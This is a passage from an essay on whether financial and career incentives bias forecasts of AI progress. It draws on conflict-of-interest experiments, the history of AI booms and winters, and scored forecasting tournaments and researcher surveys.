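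AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the gap instead, since people who work on AGI may know something that other researchers don't. They may also be prone to wishful thinking, a bias unrelated to selection. The gap would look the same in every case. Selection can also shift the field's average forecast without making it wrong. In the invented example, it moves the average from 2045 to 2034, which would be correct if AGI arrived in 2034.

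### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more accusatory argument in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build it sooner. A colleague had called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation. She called her evidence suggestive and did not claim proof.

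Her first premise is that forecasts of early success attract money. She pointed to the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project later won hundreds of millions of euros in European funding but didn't produce the simulated brain. The example supports her premise, but a single failure doesn't show how often promises that attract money turn out to be unfounded.

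She also argued that fear of a rival makes people more willing to spend money, as it did in the late 1950s, when American officials warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. But rivals are sometimes real, so warnings about them need to be checked like any other claim.

Secrecy matters to her argument because outsiders can't refute reasons they haven't seen. But they can't be persuaded by those reasons either, so a forecast with secret grounds is cheap talk and should leave a listener's beliefs roughly unchanged. It shouldn't make the listener more doubtful, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep promising results from competitors.

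Taylor's remaining premise is that people who doubt short timelines have social reasons to keep quiet, so the public hears too little from them. That may have been true in her circle in 2019, but it is a poor description of 2026, when LeCun has founded a company on the view that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate fraud, but most of Taylor's argument doesn't depend on fraud. If funders favour early dates and colleagues frown on doubt, honest people will end up repeating early dates to each other. She was right to warn that the number of believers was weak evidence, but that doesn't mean they were mistaken. The 20 years end in 2039. Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years from January 2026 falls well within them, and Huang thinks AGI is already here. Both men have a stake in the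 answer, as did the organisation Taylor criticised, which may still turn out to be right.

### Advisers who gain from high estimates

Neither the selection argument nor Taylor's essay includes a test of how money affects a particular speaker. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran such a test with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the details. They divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value.

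Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses read a note in large type disclosing how the adviser earned money. Advisers also gave a private estimate and got a bonus if it was accurate, so they had a reason to report what they really thought.

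| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

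The incentive changed what advisers said far more than what they privately thought. Their private estimates were slightly higher when they gained from high guesses, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This looks mostly like strategic exaggeration, with perhaps a little motivated belief.

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. Cain suggests that they expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate, or that they felt entitled to exaggerate because estimators had been warned. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more after a warning, but by much less than they needed to.

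In the coin-jar experiment, estimators advised by people with an undisclosed interest were about as accurate as those who heard honest advice. Students tended to underestimate the value of the coins, so honest suggestions were on average $1.68 too low, while the biased ones were $2.00 too high. If disinterested people tend to underestimate AI progress, exaggeration by interested forecasters could accidentally bring the public closer to the truth. It could also overshoot, as it did when advisers disclosed their interest.

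Cain reports a second experiment that removed the accident, with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Honest advisers suggested about $204,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000, and about $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. A later replication also found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but found little effect on the people they advised.

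*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports that disclosure reduced bias in settings where advisers felt that clients should come first, and increased it where they felt that self-interest was normal. A sales pitch probably belongs to the second group, so when an AI executive jokes about owning shares before giving a forecast, the disclosure may not make the forecast more reliable.

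Listeners aren't good at using warnings either. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted an artificially high answer. The suggestions still pulled their answers up or down, and the warning made no significant difference. Maderer (2019) describes a similar result, in which telling scientific reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest didn't change their ratings of the papers.

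Evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law requiring drug companies to disclose payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, including generics. A later federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

### Persuading oneself first

The coin advisers barely changed their private views, perhaps because they were only writing numbers on a form. People who have to persuade someone face to face may need to believe what they say. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since a person who believes a claim gives no signs of lying.

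*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether people become more confident in their own performance when they can profit from persuading others of it. The 288 participants, in groups of four, first took an intelligence test. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, all 288 privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. Because half of the participants were in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. The average was 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone and 57.8% among the others.

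This result stops being statistically significant if one unusually modest participant is left out, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 400 people. They found a larger gap, 60.8% versus 54.4%.

They also tested whether confidence improves employers' ratings. Each contestant received a hint about their result in the form of a coloured ball, which was misleading a quarter of the time. Some people therefore became more confident by luck, and employers rated them more highly. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point. At that rate, the four to six points that people added to their own confidence would have raised the estimate by one or two points.

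Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern and identified part of the mechanism. Participants who expected to persuade others looked for information in ways that tended to bring them good news. Someone raising money for Ledgerwell could do this without noticing, by asking the engineers for the best demonstration rather than a typical one.

These effects are modest, but the participants had only minutes to persuade themselves and only €15 to gain. A founder may pitch the same forecast every week for five years. AI timelines also leave more room for self-persuasion than test scores do, because a wrong forecast may not be corrected for a decade, if ever. Self-persuasion may therefore be stronger among founders than among students, although nobody has shown this by measuring founders' private beliefs before and after they start raising money.

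### What stock analysts and drug trials add

Financial analysts resemble AI forecasters more closely, because they are professionals with careers at stake. When a company first sells shares to the public, it hires a bank, known as the lead underwriter, to run the sale. The bank's analysts may then advise investors to buy the shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) examined 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and 214 recommendations to buy their shares.

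A year after the recommendation, shares recommended by the underwriter's analysts were on average 5.3% behind those of similar-sized companies, while shares recommended by analysts at other banks were 13.1% ahead. A difference in skill can't easily explain this, because 12 of the 14 main banks did better when they recommended companies underwritten by another bank.

Prices also moved as the cheap talk example suggests they would. They rose by an average of 3.5% when an analyst recommended buying, and fell by 12.7% when an analyst withdrew that recommendation. Analysts had reasons to be positive, so investors gave more weight to their negative views. Some of the fall may have been a reaction to the bad news that prompted the withdrawal.

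Michaely and Womack weighed three explanations for the bias. Analysts may have praised clients strategically, to please them, and a Morgan Stanley memo did tell staff not to make "negative or controversial comments about our clients". Analysts may also have come to believe in companies they had worked with for months. Or there may have been a selection effect, in which the bank won the business because it sincerely valued the company more highly than its rivals did. When the researchers polled 26 finance professionals, 23 chose the strategic explanation over selection, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are interesting because they reflect badly on their own profession, but the poll measured only opinions, and the share prices fit all three explanations.

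Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argued that securities law made it risky for companies to share good news directly, and that conflicted analysts were a credible way of passing it on. His argument may be relevant to AI companies, whose insiders also know things that outsiders don't. But in 1990 and 1991, the recommendations of underwriters' analysts did much worse than those of other analysts. They should have done better if underwriters' analysts had been passing on better information.

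Medicine has far more data on sponsored research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find the product effective and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

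The sponsored studies did at least as well on the usual quality checks, and were more often satisfactorily blinded, meaning that the people involved didn't know who had received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Cochrane concludes that standard checks miss an industry bias. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival. Companies might also run trials on the drugs most likely to work, which would raise their success rate without any distortion. Because the evidence comes from comparing studies and not from experiments, it can't fully separate bias from this choice of promising drugs.

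The pattern persists in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and others together.

AI developers who test their own models face the same kinds of choices as drug companies running trials. They decide which benchmark to use, which rival to include and how long to let each system work on a problem. A developer can follow good procedure at every step and still publish a comparison that makes its model look better than it is.

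### Experiments that use claims about AI

Two experiments vary what people read about AI, but not whether the source gains by being believed. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Some packets described AI systems as if they were people who think and decide, some used neutral wording, and a "Doomsday" packet compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, surveyed 1,491 Americans to see how news about AI affects their trust in it.

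The coin-jar and intelligence-test experiments don't show how much incentives distort AI executives' claims. Executives have far more to gain than students do, which could make the distortion larger, but it could also be smaller because they deal with the same investors for years and can be sued for false statements.

Researchers could measure how a forecaster's interests affect listeners by showing people the same AI forecast, attributed variously to a founder with shares, a professor without any and a critic with a book to sell. To study the effect on forecasters, they could tell half of a group of AI engineers that they will later pitch the technology to investors, then ask the whole group to forecast benchmark scores six months ahead in private, with a prize for accuracy. Higher forecasts from the half preparing to pitch would be evidence of motivated belief about AI. Researchers could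 later compare the forecasts with the actual scores to see which half was more accurate.

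## What the earlier AI booms show

Four well-documented cases from AI's history show how promises and research money can affect each other. Experiments such as the coin-jar study can isolate the effect of a small payment, but they can't show how this interaction develops over a decade. A promise attracted money in some of the cases, while in others the money came first, and the people who spent it or handed it out wanted a promise to justify it.

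### The perceptron

In July 1958, the US Office of Naval Research held a press event in Washington to announce that it was funding the perceptron, a machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simplified artificial neurons that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt said later versions would recognise people and call out their names and, after one more difficult step, translate speech instantly.

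The demonstration was modest. An IBM computer simulated a perceptron that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the machine judged similarity by how much two images overlapped, so it couldn't recognise a square as the same shape once the square had moved elsewhere in its field of view. Rosenblatt admitted this in his technical papers, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems. He also complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

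His sponsor was happier with the coverage. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding, told Olazaran that his office had welcomed it because a government body needs publicity to keep public support. The Navy had decided to pay for the perceptron before the public promise was made, and it had its own reason to make the project sound important.

Rosenblatt was famous, but he didn't get the largest grants. Marvin Denicoff, another official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer in the 1960s. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, but Rosenblatt never attracted that much. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt didn't offer a large practical benefit. A colleague at Cornell University remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the cuts around 1970. The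 colleague may have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other work, which included memory experiments on rats.

Rosenblatt's critics were competing for the same funds. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. In 1969 they published a book of mathematical proofs about what perceptrons couldn't do. Papert later acknowledged that they were motivated partly by seeing funding "dissipated" on neural networks. Their proofs mainly concerned machines with a single layer of adjustable connections, but many readers thought the book had shown that neural networks in general were limited.

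That verdict was wrong, since today's language models are neural networks with many layers. Neural networks now also recognise faces and translate speech, as Rosenblatt predicted, but this took decades longer than his 1958 audience had reason to expect. Olazaran argues that "exaggerated claims" became the standard explanation for the perceptron's decline partly because Rosenblatt's opponents won. This is a good account of how the story spread, but the Navy's expectations were still premature.

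### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In machine translation, researchers and IBM promised results before most of the funding arrived. On January 7, 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words and word parts (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said the company would design a special translating machine on a similar schedule, Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times.

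Dostert seems to have been sincere. He went to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic, returned an enthusiast, and then organised a demonstration to prove that the idea could work. He also understood his audience, and chose Russian for political reasons at a time when American officials worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities.

In 1964, the agencies paying for this research set up an Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, known as ALPAC, to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put federal spending on machine translation at $19.8 million. Georgetown's first listed grant, in June 1956, was for $100,000, of which $65,000 came from the Central Intelligence Agency. Almost half of the total came from the Air Force:

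| Fiscal year | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force spending ($ million) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 2.05 | 0.68 |

Dostert's five-year deadline passed in January 1959, but this evidently didn't deter the Air Force, which spent about two-thirds of its machine translation money in the fiscal years after that. The website History of Information credits the 1954 claims with encouraging governments to invest, and the order of events fits. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and American spending on science of all kinds rose sharply. Machine translation might have received much of its funding even if Dostert had been more cautious.

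After eight years, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its machine translations, and the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. In a 1965 test on physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

ALPAC also observed that the 1954 translations were more readable than the output of four systems ten years later. The early team had used simple, selected sentences such as "They prepare TNT", while the later systems translated a real article on space biology. The 1954 translations were genuine, but ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

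ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was already a sceptic. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a 1961 panel at which Minsky bet that computers would one day read handwriting faster than people, and Pierce asked whether he would live that long. Pierce's scepticism is a reason to check ALPAC's work, but the committee based its main conclusions on tests and costs. It also found that the supply of translators exceeded demand, so promoters had overstated the need for machine translation as well as its abilities.

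ALPAC wanted some research on language to continue, and Pierce recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Support for translation systems nevertheless collapsed. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and that interest in the subject became "something to keep quiet about". In another history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins says it ended most funding for a decade and that research revived in the 1980s.

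### Government funding and the Lighthill report

Olazaran, drawing on work by the sociologist James Fleck, reports that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding for ten years from 1964, and that most of it went to a few favoured centres. Leading researchers at these centres made large promises. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

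ARPA's money can't explain the first of these promises, because the agency didn't exist until 1958. A later account also suggests that the optimism was sincere. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, and that this seemed plausible at the time.

In a 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston of MIT said that when AI funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This resembles the promise-requirement cycle, except that researchers kept raising their promises. Winston blamed a shortage of money, which suggests that exaggeration may be worst when researchers are struggling for funds, rather than when investors are generous.

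Researchers could also benefit from exaggerations they hadn't made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. The article also claimed that the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey could work alone on the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Charles Rosen, one of the robot's developers, told Olazaran that the article contained "much rubbish" but had brought the group a lot of notoriety, which Olazaran thinks helped it get funding.

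Programs that did well on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that AI seemed to be growing explosively when he visited MIT in 1974, but within a few years "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

The mathematician James Lighthill criticized AI research in a 1973 report, which the British government used as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. ARPA reduced its AI funding at about the same time. But growth in American science funding had already slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget required Pentagon research to have direct military relevance. Those pressures affected many fields outside AI, so the American cuts weren't simply a punishment for AI hype.

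Historians disagree about whether AI as a whole went into decline. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up. Muehlhauser didn't compile the yearly spending figures needed to settle the question.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In a 1980 lecture to the German Informatics Society, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum promised that they would have great economic importance in fields from medical diagnosis to mineral prospecting. *Artificial intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2023) treats this lecture as the start of a new, commercial promise in Germany.

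In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report, and German officials took more interest in AI. They acted before anyone could know whether the plan would work. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a promise driving funding, and much of the money went to Japan's competitors.

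Some of the systems worked. One, R1, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use and saved an estimated $10 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

But these are famous successes, and most companies had less to show. In Germany, expert systems spread slowly, and by the end of the decade businesses and officials could see that the results fell far short of what they had expected. Many companies then cut their AI research deeply. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s and had produced experimental computers but no commercial breakthrough.

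Several leading researchers had warned of this. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott said that high expectations might end in disaster, and urged colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. These warnings deserve some weight because AI researchers were benefiting from the boom. But the older researchers also had an interest in steady funding, and some thought real progress would need the kind of basic research they did.

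### What AI specialists say about their own promises

For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Vassilis Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly from 2017 to 2019, early in the current boom. They said that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear too much. Many also admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funding. Some were "romantic" researchers who wanted to advance AI as a science, while others treated the hype as an opportunity and adapted their proposals to government priorities.

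These admissions are better evidence of strategic exaggeration than most outsiders could supply, because they are unflattering to the people who made them. But they concern slight exaggeration in funding bids and don't show that the same people misjudged AI's long-term prospects.

Hirsch-Kreinsen used documents and 19 expert interviews to explain why AI kept attracting support in Germany after its disappointments. He argues that AI is a "promising technology", meaning that its supporters revive interest by renewing a general promise in a new form. Because the promise is vague, scientists, companies and politicians can each see something they want in it. Germany's history partly fits this account. During the 1990s, the exaggerated promises and much of the company money disappeared, but the institutes they had helped create during the boom survived and continued to do useful work on neural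 networks and other kinds of machine learning.

Like other work in the sociology of expectations, his approach can't establish how much of a promise is true. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) nevertheless concludes that talk of an imminent breakthrough is broadly exaggerated and that AI will probably spread gradually. This conclusion now looks too cautious, given how fast the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown.

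### Was early AI as overhyped as people say?

People often argue that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has disappointed repeatedly. Muehlhauser tested the historical part of this argument by reading several histories of AI and tracking down the original sources of many predictions. He agreed that some of the field's founders had been far too optimistic between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for instance, the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would cause an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970, he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

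But he found that some famous examples were weaker than they looked, including the Life quotation and Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon said people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant what people now call AGI. This argument is only partly convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere, so Simon may have meant his statement literally.

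Muehlhauser's second point is that the boom of the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow programs. A collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992 about human-level AI. All three were based on estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power and had little to do with expert systems. If he is right, the field has had only one early episode of failed AGI forecasts, and the failures of the 1980s mainly involved narrow programs.

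Muehlhauser also found plenty of doubt in the early years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods in 1965 that Muehlhauser thinks was largely correct. Most early AI papers gave no timeline. Sceptical scientists may have had less reason to write about the subject, so the surviving quotations may make the field look more optimistic than it was.

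Muehlhauser admits that hindsight may affect his view of the critics. His employer, Open Philanthropy, also had an interest because it was considering how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI, which are more urgent if optimistic forecasts deserve to be taken seriously. But readers can check his sources, and he reported considerable evidence that the founders were wrong.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple way to calculate how much this history should affect later forecasts. It estimates the chance of success from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After three failed booms, the chance that the next one succeeds is one in five. After a single failure, it is one in three. The history matters, but both figures leave out what people know about the technology itself. Simon's audience in 1957 had a few simple programs to go on, whereas people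 judging a forecast today can test the models.

### How "AI winter" became a story with its own uses

McDermott used "AI winter" to warn about the future, but writers later also applied it to the past, usually to the mid-1970s and the years around 1990. Galanos objects that AI is a collection of techniques, many of which kept developing during the supposed winters, and that the metaphor implies winter must come again. The dates also depend on the country. German researchers held their first organised meeting on AI in February 1975, two years after Lighthill's report, and the field was growing there while it was losing funding in Britain.

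People with different aims have used the story. In 1988, a writer on neural networks blamed Rosenblatt's overselling for the field's long setback and insisted that colleagues avoid the same mistake, which also made the new generation look more responsible than the old one. Critics use the story to predict the next collapse. Hirsch-Kreinsen quotes several who did so in 2021 and 2022, shortly before ChatGPT set off a much larger boom. An essay on the news site Space War retells the Navy's 1958 claims as a warning about current AI. Someone who wanted to encourage investors could use the same events to argue that sceptics had abandoned the right idea too early.

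These cases can show how a promise leads to money, or money to a promise, and sometimes which came first. They can't show how often promises about AI fail, because historians chose them for their drama. A project that promised a modest improvement in 1962 and delivered it by 1965 is unlikely to appear in a history of hype. Measuring the failure rate would require a list of forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out, with the date each one gave and what had happened by then.

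## Forecasts scored against what happened

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an early collection of AI forecasts held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It included 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

In this collection, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts also found that futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, and that people outside all these groups gave the latest dates, though it had only six statements since 2000 from each of these two groups. The people with the most invested in AGI tended to expect it soonest, but most of the recent forecasts were still unresolved, so nobody could say which group was right.

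In an early poll, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people, and their median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the largest group of respondents, 72 people who had attended a conference on AGI, typically gave earlier dates than the rest.

Some people in the field expected slow progress. In 1972, Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and most thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. None expected it within ten years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25, and 25% said it would never happen. Ten years have now passed without superintelligence, as the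 fellows predicted. But *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027, which would prove more than 90% of the fellows wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Few of them have much to gain from exaggerating AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

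Experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks. On average, experts had given the four outcomes a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%.

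Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a probability of 0.023 and scored about 0.95, while the experts gave 0.086 and scored about 0.84. Both groups did much worse than someone with no idea who said 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss as bad luck than one, but they aren't four separate pieces of evidence, because the same advances in language models lay behind them.

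On the climate questions, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of about 30. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which is what selection or a professional stake would produce. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

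Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Extending the trend might therefore predict next year's benchmark scores as well as a superforecaster would.

### The LEAP panel and company leaders

In June 2025, the institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts forecast much later dates than company leaders do. In January 2025, Amodei forecast AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

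The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, based on answers from April and May 2026. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

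One widely repeated LEAP result needed a correction. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and finds new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest to reality, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. Someone who is 99% sure that 23% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure of it. The institute changed its wording after readers pointed this out. The panel still expects less than Amodei does, but its answers don't show how likely it thinks his forecast is.

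LEAP also offers a direct, if weak, test of whether people's forecasts reflect their employers' interests. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. Industry people did not consistently expect faster progress than the other groups. However, only 20 of the 76 industry people worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the test provides little evidence about those with the largest stakes.

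*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also think AI could by then do at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of American workers think this of their own jobs. Anthropic published these figures about five weeks before its shares began trading, when it stood to gain a great deal from high expectations. The survey suggests that the public forecasts of Anthropic's leaders resemble what employees believe. But employees own shares too, and they may have joined because they already held these views. They also report larger productivity gains from AI, with 59% saying it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work.

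The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected that in 2026 the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, a level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. The score came from only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven percentage points.

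In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-range risks. Being too cautious about next year is therefore weak evidence that someone is also too cautious about 2050, though they may be.

### What moved researchers' dates by 13 years

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

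ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and two open letters about AI's dangers made headlines. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because they saw better models or because so many people around them were talking about AI.

Both surveys included 32 identical questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry. The forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had learned something about the technology, one might expect these dates to move as much as the general date. On its own, the smaller shift seems to favour publicity as the explanation for the change in the general date.

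But most of the tasks were forecast to be only a few years away to begin with. The general forecast fell from 37 years away to 24, and a separate forecast for automating every occupation fell from 142 years away to 93, each a cut of about a third. The same cut would bring forward the date of a task eight years away by less than two years, after allowing for the year between the surveys. The task dates actually moved forward by one year on average, which is smaller, but not strikingly smaller.

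Other evidence suggests that the models themselves changed minds. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. If so, researchers had less reason to change their minds, although forecasts can look right on average and still miss the progress in language.

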